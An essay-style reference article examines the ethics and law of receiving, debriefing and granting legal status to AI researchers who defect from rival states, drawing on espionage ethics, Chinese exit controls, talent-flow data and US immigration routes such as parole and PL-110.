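# Ethics and accountability of retaining and debriefing AI specialists who defect from rival states

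## What counts as a defecting AI specialist, and why states question them

A defector is a person who leaves the service or control of their home state and gives a rival state knowledge that the home state wants to keep secret. In the twentieth century, governments most prized defectors from intelligence services and weapons programmes. Governments now also have reason to want the engineers and researchers who build the most capable AI systems, because these specialists know things about a rival's work that satellites and published papers do not reveal.

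The receiving state, which takes the defector in, has to decide whether to accept them and under what law, how to question them, how much to believe, and what it owes them after questioning ends. Debriefing is planned questioning of a cooperative person to record what they know. Interrogation is questioning someone whom the state holds or suspects, or who does not want to talk. Retention is keeping a defector available by agreement, by making them dependent on the state, or by detention. In intelligence work, a source is a person whose knowledge officers use.

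As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly acknowledged retaining or debriefing a defecting AI specialist. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because agencies hide defectors for years, partly for the defectors' own safety. Without acknowledged cases, most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

### Five people who look alike

Most people who take AI knowledge to another country are changing jobs, not defecting. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then went back to China in 2023 to found the AI company Moonshot (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). He took home the skills and publication record that a doctorate is meant to provide.

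A refugee is someone who is outside their own country and has a well-founded fear of persecution there, for instance over religion or political opinion. They don't need to know anything useful, and such knowledge doesn't strengthen their claim to protection.

A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or a breach of rules, whether or not they leave their country. An engineer who tells a regulator that her laboratory skipped its safety tests is a whistleblower even if she stays in her job. It can be hard to tell a whistleblower from a defector. Edward Snowden gave American surveillance documents to journalists in 2013 and has lived in Russia since. Admirers call him a whistleblower and critics call him a defector. Under the definition above, whether he is a defector depends on whether he gave Russia anything, which he denies.

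A defector in place has changed sides but stays in their post and reports secretly. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, passed designs to the CIA for about six years without leaving Moscow. The Soviets arrested him in 1985 and executed him the next year. Such a source supplies new information for as long as he survives, while the knowledge of someone who has left starts going out of date immediately.

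One person can be a refugee, a whistleblower and a defector at once. Refugee status depends on what the person would face at home, whistleblowing on what they disclose, and defection on whom they give it to. A state that treats someone only as a defector may overlook its obligations to them as a refugee.

### Charles Lieber's move to Shenzhen

News reports can make a change of job sound like a defection. Fox News wrote that Charles Lieber, who was a Harvard nanoscientist and not an AI researcher, "fled for China", a phrase that suits a defector better than a man taking a new post. Justice Department prosecutors alleged that he became a "Strategic Scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology in 2011 without Harvard's knowledge, and held a contract under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment programme, from about 2012 to 2017. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying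 to federal investigators about those ties and of tax offences. He served two days in prison and six months under house arrest. Reuters (2026) reported that he arrived in Shenzhen on 28 April 2025 and now runs i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute for brain-computer interfaces, with its own chip-making equipment and access to primate laboratories that he lacked at Harvard.

Lieber does not fit the definition of a defector. The jury convicted him of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences, not of passing secrets. While he was on supervised release, the court approved at least three trips to China in 2024, one of them for "employment networking". His Shenzhen employer, SMART, lists his email address on its website, which a state would be unlikely to allow for a secret source. On the public evidence, he took expertise with him, some of it gained on projects that the US Defense Department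 had funded with more than $8 million.

The objection to the move is still serious, because a rival can gain a military advantage from a scientist who breaks no secrecy rule. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that China had turned American openness against the United States. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) took what they called a contrarian view, that the return of senior scientists to China may hurt American interests less than people imagine. This dispute is about hiring and export controls, since states don't need to debrief a scientist who publishes his work.

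The case also shows a weakness in the definition. If a defector is someone who gives away what the home state wants to keep secret, then the home state decides who counts. A government that widens its secrecy rules can turn someone who changes jobs into a defector, even if that person's behavior is the same as before. China has moved some way in this direction, with rules that let officials stop citizens from leaving for months or years after certain export-control breaches, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). A receiving state therefore does better to consider what a person discloses than to adopt the home state's label.

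### How many AI researchers move

Ordinary moves between the United States and China vastly outnumber anything that could count as defection. The fullest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Earlier editions used the same proxy, so the years are comparable.

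| Carnegie Endowment's measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of sampled researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

More Chinese researchers now stay at home, but those who cross the Pacific still mostly move to the United States. In the 2025 sample, the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729. Those who settle in America tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later, ten in China and three elsewhere. Later cohorts may be less likely to stay. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* cites an Economist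 analysis that found the rate of return to China from abroad rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

China wants to recruit foreign AI researchers as well as returnees. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants, but it struggles to attract foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have an American one, by The Economist's count in La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. These figures are a reason not to treat origin as a sign of anything. Suspicion of that whole group has already done harm. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identify as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US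 government.

Although many AI specialists move openly between countries, a state may still want to question defectors, partly because many of the people with the most sensitive knowledge have never made such a move. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. So had ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers.

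### What an insider knows that documents do not show

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, attributes 91.6 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry. Companies publish less about their models than they used to. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code and four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of the largest models. Outsiders can still estimate how much computation it took to train a model from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it.

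An insider can fill in much of the rest. Failed experiments are perhaps the least visible part, because laboratories publish what worked. A list of them could save a competitor months of work and a great deal of computing time. An insider can also describe training methods, including the mixture of data, the order in which a model is trained on it, and the techniques that keep a run going when some of its many thousands of chips fail. Someone in procurement or construction knows where the chips came from, which intermediaries handled them, and how many are actually running. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not which project is running inside. Only staff know how the laboratory handles safety in practice, including which tests it runs, what the results were, and whether a manager overruled them.

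Some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but they show little about how the developer made it and nothing about models the developer has not released.

### Three uses, and why the ethics differ

A state can use a defector's knowledge to judge the threat from a rival's AI, including how capable its systems are, how soon better ones will come, and whether anyone has them under control. This use is the easiest to defend because governments that misjudge each other's AI may race unnecessarily or fail to prepare when they should, and an honest insider can reassure a government as well as alarm it. The risk is that a false account may change a whole policy. For this purpose, the state needs to know about the scale, aims and safety practices of the rival's work, but seldom how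 to reproduce its systems.

States could also question defectors to check whether their home state is keeping an agreement on AI. This use is still hypothetical because no treaty in force caps the size of AI training runs or requires states to declare their data centres, though some proposals for such a treaty would offer informants asylum. A state that has signed a limit has given up much of its claim to keep violations secret, and a specialist who reveals a violation is close to being a whistleblower, even when reporting it to a rival state.

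Using a defector's knowledge to improve the receiving state's own AI is the hardest use to justify. Much of that knowledge belongs to a company, and to colleagues who have wronged nobody. If a competing firm had obtained it this way, a court might well call it theft of trade secrets. A specialist who left because the AI race frightened her would also have helped to speed it up. The usual defence is that the rival is dangerous and that staying ahead of it protects everyone. That may be true in a given case, but Beijing could say the same about an American engineer who defected to China, so the argument cannot justify the practice to anyone who does not already accept the speaker's view of the two states. Safety techniques are a partial exception, because other people benefit when a rival's systems are less likely to go wrong.

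In practice, these uses overlap. To estimate how strong a model a data centre could produce, an analyst has to know how efficient the laboratory's training methods are, and a detailed enough answer would let the recipient copy those methods. Restricting which questions may be asked is therefore not enough. It matters at least as much who receives the answers and whether the specialist had any say in that, since a specialist may agree to one use and refuse another.

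### What older cases can and cannot stand in for

The substitute evidence comes from intelligence officers and from specialists in nuclear, missile and biological weapons. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, came to the United States in 1964. The CIA doubted his bona fides (whether he was who he claimed to be and had come for the reasons he gave) and confined him for more than three years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who left for Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, were senior scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme. They described an effort that was far larger than Western governments had understood and that breached a treaty Moscow had signed. The Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball was a fabricator, a source who invents or knowingly inflates information. The United States used his false claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories in its case for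 the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, turned up in the United States in 2009 and returned to Iran in 2010. Iran hanged him in 2016.

The human lessons of these cases probably apply well to AI specialists, but the technical lessons apply less well. An AI engineer can be as frightened for her relatives as Amiri was for his, and as tempted as Curveball to say what the questioner hopes to hear.

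Alibek's secrets belonged to the Soviet state, whereas an AI engineer usually works for a private company, which has rights of its own and competitors in the receiving state that would want to read the transcript. AI developers also publish far more than weapons laboratories did, so a debriefer has more material to check an account against, though a fabricator can study the same material beforehand.

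The knowledge ages quickly, too. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper came out in December 2025 and its V4 paper in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which an American laboratory releases a leading model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind. A training method that is valuable in spring may be widely known by winter. The site of a data centre or the name of a chip smuggler stays useful for longer. An agency that wants the short-lived information has a reason to hurry, but it takes time to find out whether the person is telling the truth.

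### A hypothetical engineer

In an invented case, an engineer who builds computing clusters at a large AI laboratory in a rival state attends a conference in a third country, where she asks officials of the receiving state for protection. Her husband and child are with her, but her parents and brother are still at home. She carries a copy of the laboratory's training code. She says that she set up the network of an undeclared data centre with 50,000 AI chips, and that colleagues have told her a very large model will be trained there.

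So far she is not a defector, because she has handed nothing over. She may already be a refugee, depending on what her home state would do to her. Whether she is also a whistleblower depends on whether the data centre breaks any rule. Her husband has disclosed nothing and may know nothing.

This hypothetical engineer's information varies in quality. She worked on the network, so she can describe it first-hand, and her account could help the receiving state judge a threat and, if a treaty existed, check compliance. What she says about the planned model is hearsay. An expert can examine the code without trusting her, but its most obvious use is to improve the receiving state's own AI.

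Some arithmetic gives a sense of what the chip count would mean. Suppose each chip matches Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the site would perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations.

That is about eight times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. But 50,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million. On these assumptions, the site is large and its secrecy is interesting, but this doesn't prove a leap ahead. Chips several times faster would change this assessment, and the engineer in this invented example should know which chips the site uses, having wired them together.

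She has very little time. Her employer expects her back when the conference ends. The state will want to know where she went, and it can reach her parents and brother.

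## Deciding whether to encourage or accept a defection

Inviting someone to defect needs a stronger justification than accepting someone who asks for help. An invitation endangers a person who may have been content at work, and may offer them money. If their home state catches them, the inviting state shares the blame. Someone who asks for help has already made a choice and may already be in danger, so turning them away can also do harm.

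Governments invite defections both openly and covertly. In May 2025 the CIA released videos in Mandarin that urged Chinese officials to make contact, and Beijing condemned them. The CIA was at least honest about who was asking. An officer who befriends a researcher at a conference under a false name is also inviting her to defect, but she can't judge the offer properly without knowing who is making it. Even when a researcher makes the first approach, officials can end up encouraging her to defect, for instance by answering a hesitant question with an offer of cash.

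### When giving away secrets can be right

A defector breaks promises to an employer and often to a government, and a state that invites her encourages her to break them. Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, has written perhaps the fullest defence of such encouragement. In a summary of her book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, Fabre (2022) argues that espionage can be right, and sometimes a duty, but only to protect people's fundamental moral rights from wrongful threats. On this view, a promise of secrecy doesn't oblige anyone to help conceal a plan to violate those rights. The spying must also be necessary, effective and proportionate. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fabre thinks much of what intelligence agencies do may fail these conditions.

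In *Reply to Critics* (2023), Fabre defends spying on a company that supplies an unjust aggressor with weapons, but rejects economic espionage for any purpose other than protecting fundamental rights. On this view, a state could ask an engineer about an AI system that her government was preparing for an unprovoked attack on power grids, but could not ask her for training methods to help its own companies sell a better product. Most AI laboratories fall between a weapons supplier and an ordinary business, since the same model can write advertising copy and help to plan a cyberattack.

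Ross Bellaby, an intelligence ethicist at the University of Sheffield, objected that states mostly spy on companies for competitive advantage, and that this hurts innocent people who depend on the rival's industries. Fabre accepts that unclear cases may call for extreme caution but still thinks states may spy in clear ones. A government that wants to recruit AI staff on these terms has to show that a particular project threatens people's rights, not just that the rival is ahead. Invoking national security isn't enough either. As the reviewer of Fabre's book points out, the term can cover almost anything a country regards as its way of life, including, for much of the last century, the White Australia Policy.

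Felix Westeren argues in *Against Treason* that treason against a minimally just state is a distinct wrong, which Fabre's account misses, because it undermines people's ability to meet their political obligations. Fabre agrees that treason needs justifying, so the dispute is partly about what it takes to outweigh the wrong. Westeren's objection would apply fully to an American engineer who took secrets to Beijing. It might not apply fully to an engineer leaving a state that jails peaceful critics, because the duty not to commit treason depends on the state being minimally just, though the receiving state is hardly an impartial judge of whether its rival meets that standard. Westeren also notes that arguments from broken promises suit officials who have signed secrecy agreements better than ordinary citizens, and an engineer at a private company may have promised the state nothing.

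Youngjae Lee (2012), in *Punishing Disloyalty?*, argues that disloyalty is wrong because the citizen takes over decisions that belong to the state, not because it is a betrayal. Applied strictly, this view would also condemn the British volunteers who fought in the Spanish Civil War and the French who joined the Allies against the Vichy government. It is more persuasive as a warning about how little one person knows. An engineer who connects computers sees a small part of a programme and may misread its purpose, and she knows even less about what the receiving state will do with her information.

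### How much harm a threat can justify

A good cause does not justify every method. Bellaby's chapter in Miller, Regan and Walsh's *National Security Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) starts from the vital interests everyone has in physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, self-worth and privacy, which intelligence operations can damage to varying degrees. Bellaby ranks methods on a "ladder of escalation", on which a more harmful method needs a graver threat to justify it and closer oversight. He also adapts six principles from the just war tradition, which concerns when and how it is permissible to fight: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality, last resort, and discrimination between legitimate and illegitimate targets.

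If methods of encouraging defection were ranked from least to most harmful, a published way of making contact might come lowest, a private approach with a truthful offer higher, and blackmail near the top. The principle of last resort would also require an agency to read what a laboratory publishes before asking anyone there to risk prison.

Critics say that rules borrowed from war are too permissive for peacetime work, which often targets people who have threatened nobody. Bellaby replies that intelligence also differs from ordinary police work, because the threats are larger, and that an agency must justify each operation separately instead of once at the start of a war. The agency should begin with mild methods and drop the target if it finds nothing. Richard Bissell, a former head of CIA covert operations, told Congress in 1975 that the CIA normally recruited agents long before it knew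 whether it would use them or for what purpose. Bellaby's conditions would rule this out, along with cultivating promising AI researchers in case they later prove useful.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and Mark Phythian, a professor of politics, draw a similar list of principles from the just war tradition in their book *Principled Spying*. One is a reasonable prospect of success. An agency would fail this test if it tempted an engineer to defect when it had no safe way to get her out, or nobody who could understand what she knew. In Zócalo Public Square's *Can Spies Be Ethical?*, they add that the best officers have a strong personal ethic and feel responsible for their agents and their agents' families, even after the work ends.

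This addition partly answers Scherf (2026), who argues in *Responsible Peacemakers* that the just war framework deals poorly with the individual officer, who lies and manipulates as part of the job. But decency is hard to check from outside, and it can weaken under pressure. David Perry, in another chapter of Miller and colleagues' collection, concluded from memoirs and interviews that officers' use of deception and coercion depends on their character and skill, how urgently their superiors want information, and whether enough volunteers come forward. The first months of an AI crisis would put pressure on all of these at once.

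### Whether specialists have accepted the risk

Some writers argue that certain people have already agreed to be targets of espionage. In *Bungee Jumping off the Moral Highground*, Tony Pfaff, then a US Army major, starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A quarterback who walks onto the field can't complain when the other team deceives or tackles him, but a spectator can. Pfaff argues that people who knowingly hold secrets that endanger another country's citizens have likewise entered the "game" of espionage.

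On this view, officers may deceive and pay such people, whether they act from love, hatred or greed. Pfaff also allows blackmail in some cases, if the person did what the blackmailer threatens to reveal. These permissions cover a weapons scientist but not a cancer researcher or the relatives of someone who holds secrets.

In one of Pfaff's examples, a scientist invents a laser for surgery, and her government classifies it because it could also destroy satellites. She does not join the weapons project. Pfaff concludes that foreign officers may not deceive or blackmail her, however badly they need the technology, though they may target the colleagues who did join. By this standard, an AI researcher doesn't become a legitimate target merely because her state declares her commercial work strategic.

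Pfaff later developed the argument with Jeffrey Tiel. *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* summarises their joint version and objects that hypothetical consent is not actual consent. Pfaff's earlier essay partly answers this by counting only expectations that are reasonable and that both sides share. But a weapons scientist may well expect foreign agencies to try blackmail without having consented to it. The objection seems decisive against blackmail and deception, though it has little force against an honest offer, because she can refuse it.

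### Consent under pressure

Consent counts only if a person knows roughly what they are agreeing to and with whom, and can refuse without the asker making them worse off. "False-flag" recruitment, in which an officer pretends to work for someone else, fails the first requirement, and Perry points out that it hides the risks from the recruit as well as the purpose. Blackmail fails the second requirement because the officer threatens to harm the person if they refuse.

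Former CIA officers disagree about how often their agency used such methods. Thomas Mulligan told Perry that his training included a strict ban on coercion, blackmail and sexual exploitation in recruiting. Others describe entrapment as a standard technique. Several thought coerced agents were unreliable, which gives an agency a practical reason to avoid coercion, apart from any moral one.

Offering money is less of a problem. A large payment is tempting to a specialist in debt, but she can refuse it and be no worse off than before. Payment does more damage when the amount depends on how alarming her information is, because that rewards exaggeration.

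Fear doesn't by itself invalidate consent. A patient who agrees to surgery because she is afraid of dying has still consented. It matters where the fear comes from and whether the person asking exploits it. International law forbids states from returning people to places where they face persecution or torture, a rule known as non-refoulement. If an engineer already has a right to this protection, an official who offers it in exchange for secrets is in effect threatening to withhold something she is owed.

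An expiring visa works similarly, except that the receiving state sets the deadline. Suppose a foreign researcher has 30 days left on her work visa, and an officer hints that a helpful conversation might solve the problem. The state could find out whether she wants to talk by extending the visa first and asking afterwards, though it would lose sources who never wanted to help.

A request to stay in post is harder to judge. An agency may tell a would-be defector that it will take her in later if she first goes back and reports in secret. A couple known in American court records as the Does say the CIA told them this. The agency has a strong reason to ask, because a defector in place keeps supplying new information. She is also poorly placed to refuse, because the agency controls her way out.

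The danger grows with time. If the chance of detection were, for illustration, 2 percent a month, a specialist's chance of going undetected for two years would be 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. Perry recounts the careers of Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky, Soviet officers who spied for the West and were reportedly executed. Popov refused to organise a resistance group among his colleagues or name possible dissidents, because a failed approach to any of them could lead back to him. In another case, the CIA gave a nervous double agent a lie-detector test and showed him someone else's chart to convince him that he could withstand KGB questioning, so anything he agreed to afterwards was based on false information about his chances.

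An agency could reasonably ask a specialist to return as a source if she already has protection and would keep it if she refused. Before she returns, the agency should tell her what has happened to others in her position and agree with her on a way out. It should also consider whether it needs her there. Fabre argues that if a listening device would do as well as a human source, a state has a duty to use the device, because infiltration is far riskier for the person.

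### Costs to people who did not choose

An engineer who defects can accept danger for herself, but she cannot accept it on her brother's behalf. In *Tinker Tailor Soldier Informer*, Ron Dudai accepts Fabre's basic case for recruitment but thinks it should consider a wider range of harms. He has in mind insurgencies where security forces recruit informers in large numbers, communities stop trusting each other, and armed groups take revenge on informers' families. Fabre concedes that mass recruitment is wrong if it does this much harm, but adds that giving it up can also lead to deaths, because security forces will miss some warnings.

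Some of these harms could carry over from war zones to AI laboratories. After a defection, investigators would presumably question everyone who had worked closely with the defector, and might treat an old friendship as evidence. One case can also cast suspicion on a whole population. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, congressional testimony for the America First Policy Institute, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) moves from one convicted engineer to the 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions who took their first degrees in China. He says that a Chinese intelligence law leaves these researchers little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands, but gives no evidence that more than a few have done so.

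Pfaff applies the doctrine of double effect to harm to bystanders. Officers must not intend the harm or use it as a means, must keep it proportionate to the goal, and must reduce it even at some risk to themselves. His rule for peacetime is stricter and forbids operations that officers know will put innocent people at risk. A state would break this rule if it invited an engineer to defect knowing that her government punishes defectors' relatives.

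Accepting someone who asks to defect is different from encouraging them to, because if a threat to relatives were enough to forbid acceptance, a government could block every defection by threatening families. The receiving state should still keep the defection quiet and, where it can, help relatives leave first. Using the defector's information can also endanger people, for example if a public accusation about a data centre reveals who must have described it.

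A publicised defection may also lead officials to restrict travel for everyone with similar knowledge, including researchers who never thought of leaving. China's existing restrictions on AI staff should not be blamed on defectors, because they came before any publicly known defection of an AI specialist and were apparently prompted by fear of leaks.

### Chinese controls on AI staff

The best-documented control is a published regulation. On 31 July 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued exit and entry provisions that took effect on 15 September. Ning Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a summary for the law firm DLA Piper, lists three grounds on which authorities may stop Chinese citizens from leaving:

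- Citizens whom the authorities have detained for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally face a ban of six months to three years.
- The same term applies to those who return to China after illegal activity abroad that endangered national security or interests.
- Citizens who break rules on export control or technology transfer, and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security, face a ban with no fixed time limit.

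The open-ended ban gives AI staff the most reason to worry. Officials must normally tell the person in writing about the facts, the legal basis and the available remedies, but they may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone could therefore learn of a ban only when they try to leave. According to Zhou, the regulation does not forbid AI researchers as a group from traveling.

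The remaining evidence comes from press reports, mostly based on anonymous sources. In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal technical information, or that Washington would detain them as leverage in negotiations. There was no formal ban.

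DeepSeek staff reportedly began handing in their passports at around the same time. In May 2026 the practice spread to senior researchers at other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relied on a Bloomberg report citing unnamed people. The article dates the first cases inconsistently, to both "earlier this year" and the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The companies reportedly told staff that they might have access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web adds that it was often unclear whether the company or the government was behind the policy, and that it could eventually cover several thousand people.

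The press also reported exit bans on the founders of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that Meta had agreed to buy for about $2 billion. Beijing later blocked the sale. If the reports are right, the bans were about who would own the company and did not require any suspicion that the founders had passed on secrets.

The informal practice may restrict researchers more than the regulation does, because an employee whose manager keeps her passport has no official decision to appeal. A person under a formal exit ban should, at least in principle, receive reasons and a way to challenge it.

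### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law and where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it as a party, though the article is still a widely accepted standard.

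The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, read the security exception narrowly in 1999. It wrote that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, and must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate in that person's case. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result under its own convention in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), which concerned a former employee of a state rocket developer. The court doubted that a travel ban still protected secrets once people could freely write to foreigners and meet them.

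For AI, this argument is only partly convincing. A travel ban does little to protect code, which a dishonest employee could send abroad without leaving the country. But it does stop foreign experts from questioning an engineer for weeks about things she never wrote down. A short restriction on someone with detailed knowledge of a military system might therefore pass the test. Confiscating passports across a whole industry without a published rule almost certainly would not. The open-ended ban in the new provisions has a legal basis but would need a convincing reason in each case and regular review.

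Democracies also restrict travel on security grounds. In 1981 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had been exposing the agency's people abroad.

A person's right to leave a country supports another state's decision to help her do so, but it does not entitle her to take her employer's code or the receiving state to ask for it.

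### Would the receiving state accept the same from its rival?

Governments tend to describe their own recruits as brave and the other side's as thieves. In a reciprocity test, the receiving state removes the names of the countries from a plan and considers whether it would accept the same conduct from its rival. Accepting the conduct means regarding the rival as acting within its rights, even while regretting the loss of secrets and prosecuting any of its own citizens who broke the law.

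Protecting a frightened person who asks for it meets the standard of reciprocity, because most governments claim the right to grant asylum and so can't consistently deny it to others. Voluntary questioning about dangers to the public probably meets that standard too. An open appeal like the CIA's videos is doubtful, because Washington would hardly tolerate a Chinese campaign urging staff at American AI laboratories to contact Beijing's intelligence service.

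The United States would be inconsistent if it encouraged defectors to bring trade secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Mahmood, he had taken more than two thousand pages on Google's AI technology to benefit China's national AI programme. An American official who told a Chinese engineer to copy her laboratory's training code before leaving would be asking her to do what American prosecutors treat as a serious crime. China is also inconsistent, since it would surely protest if Washington stopped Chinese researchers in California from flying home on the grounds that they knew too much.

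Fabre's account suggests that equal treatment misses the point, because conduct that is right for a state defending people's rights may be wrong for an aggressor. This objection is fair when judging causes. But every government thinks its own cause is just, and the test is most useful for judging methods, where a state can't rely on its rival to agree about who the aggressor is. The test also has a practical use, since if a state uses certain methods on foreign researchers, other states may well use the same methods on its own.

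### The hypothetical engineer's choices

The engineer in the invented example approached the receiving state's officials uninvited. The officials have to answer the engineer's request, and should take care not to turn it into a recruitment.

She could still go home. If nobody has noticed the meeting, that might be safest for her parents and brother, and the officials should tell her so. But if her home state has exit bans like China's, she might not be able to leave again, and she might not learn of a ban until she tried. If she went home to spy, she would also risk execution. The officials should not suggest spying while she is waiting to hear whether they will protect her.

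She could ask them or the country hosting the conference for asylum and disclose nothing. This keeps most of her choices open, though her employer will notice her absence and may assume she has disclosed what she knows. She could also become a whistleblower by taking her concerns to a journalist or an international body, but that would probably make her relatives' position worse.

The specialist could also defect and decide how much to tell. Asking her about the undeclared data centre is easier to justify than opening the training code she carries. Officials should tell her not to copy anything more, and should keep the code sealed until someone with legal authority decides what to do with it.

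Before she chooses, they owe her a plain statement that her claim to protection doesn't depend on what she brings, and that they can't guarantee her family's safety at home. They should also speak to her husband alone. He may not know why the couple is there, and he has his own parents to think about.

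## Granting entry and legal status

A specialist who asks for protection abroad needs to cross a border quickly and then have a right to stay. One legal route seldom provides both. An American official would probably consider five routes, starting with those that draw the least attention.

| US route | Who decides | Test | Speed | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A work visa | The immigration service approves an employer's petition, then a consul issues the visa | Extraordinary ability in science | 15 working days for the petition, for an extra fee, plus the consul's checks | The employer can appeal, but courts rarely review a consul's decision |
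| S visa | Homeland Security, at the request of a police or prosecuting agency | Critical information about a criminal or terrorist organisation | No deadline | The specialist can't apply, so can't appeal |
| Parole | Homeland Security | Urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit | Days, if officials want it | No appeal |
| PL-110 | The CIA director, the attorney general and the head of immigration | National security or the needs of intelligence | No deadline | The specialist can't apply, so can't appeal |
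| Asylum | An asylum officer or immigration judge | Well-founded fear of persecution | Often years | An appeal board, then a federal court |

### Work visas, informant visas and parole

A specialist can enter on a work visa without anyone having to mention intelligence. A university or an AI company petitions for her, and she arrives like any other recruit. But she needs a passport, and some Chinese AI companies reportedly hold those of their senior staff. She also has to prove her ability with evidence such as prizes and publications, which an engineer who has spent five years on secret projects may not have. The visa ties her to a sponsor, and if she loses the job she has up to 60 days to find another or leave. The sponsor may also be a competitor of her former employer that would like to see what she brought with her.

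The S visa, which Congress created for informants, rarely suits a defecting AI specialist. It covers up to 200 people a year with information about criminal organisations and 50 with information about terrorist ones. A rival state's AI laboratory is normally neither, however dangerous its work. The visa could suit someone who knows how a smuggling ring gets banned chips to that laboratory, because American prosecutors could bring a case against the ring. But she would have to give up most of her right to contest deportation, and might have to testify.

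Parole is the quickest way to bring a defector into the United States. The Department of Homeland Security lets the person enter for a limited time without formally admitting them, and can end the permission early. Parole gives officials time to arrange a longer-lasting legal status.

### The hundred places for intelligence

Congress wrote what is now section 3508 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code with people like defectors in mind. It is informally called PL-110, after Public Law 110, the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. It lets a person and their immediate family enter the country for permanent residence despite any law that would otherwise keep them out. The CIA director, the attorney general and the commissioner of immigration must first all find that admitting the person serves national security or is essential to the intelligence mission. No more than 100 people, including relatives,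 may enter this way in a fiscal year. Congress has since abolished the commissioner's agency, and Homeland Security has taken over its functions.

Before 1949, American officers made promises to agents that they had no power to keep. *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007), a draft history by CIA staff, describes the case of Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who had worked for American intelligence in Italy during the war. In late 1946 he was number 202 in the queue for Hungarian immigrants, and he did not leave Germany until the spring of 1948. A staff memorandum of September 1946 warned that no official could guarantee anyone entry, and that broken promises had already caused "serious embarrassment". In the most sensitive cases, officers smuggled people out of Germany disguised as American soldiers on leave, at a cost of $1,200 to $1,500 per person.

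In a memorandum to the House Armed Services Committee, the CIA (1949) wrote that it wanted the power to admit "a very limited number of aliens" and that this power had nothing to do with humanitarian immigration. The House Judiciary Committee wanted to remove the section granting this power for further study, but Congress kept it.

At first the CIA rarely used this power, bringing in just two people in 1949 and 1950. Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director at the time, promised the attorney general that he would use it only for urgent operational needs, and accepted that the government could deport the people admitted for anything they did after they arrived. The agency gave the Senate its total for 1949 to 1982, but censors removed the figure from the released history, so outsiders can't tell how close the agency has come to the limit.

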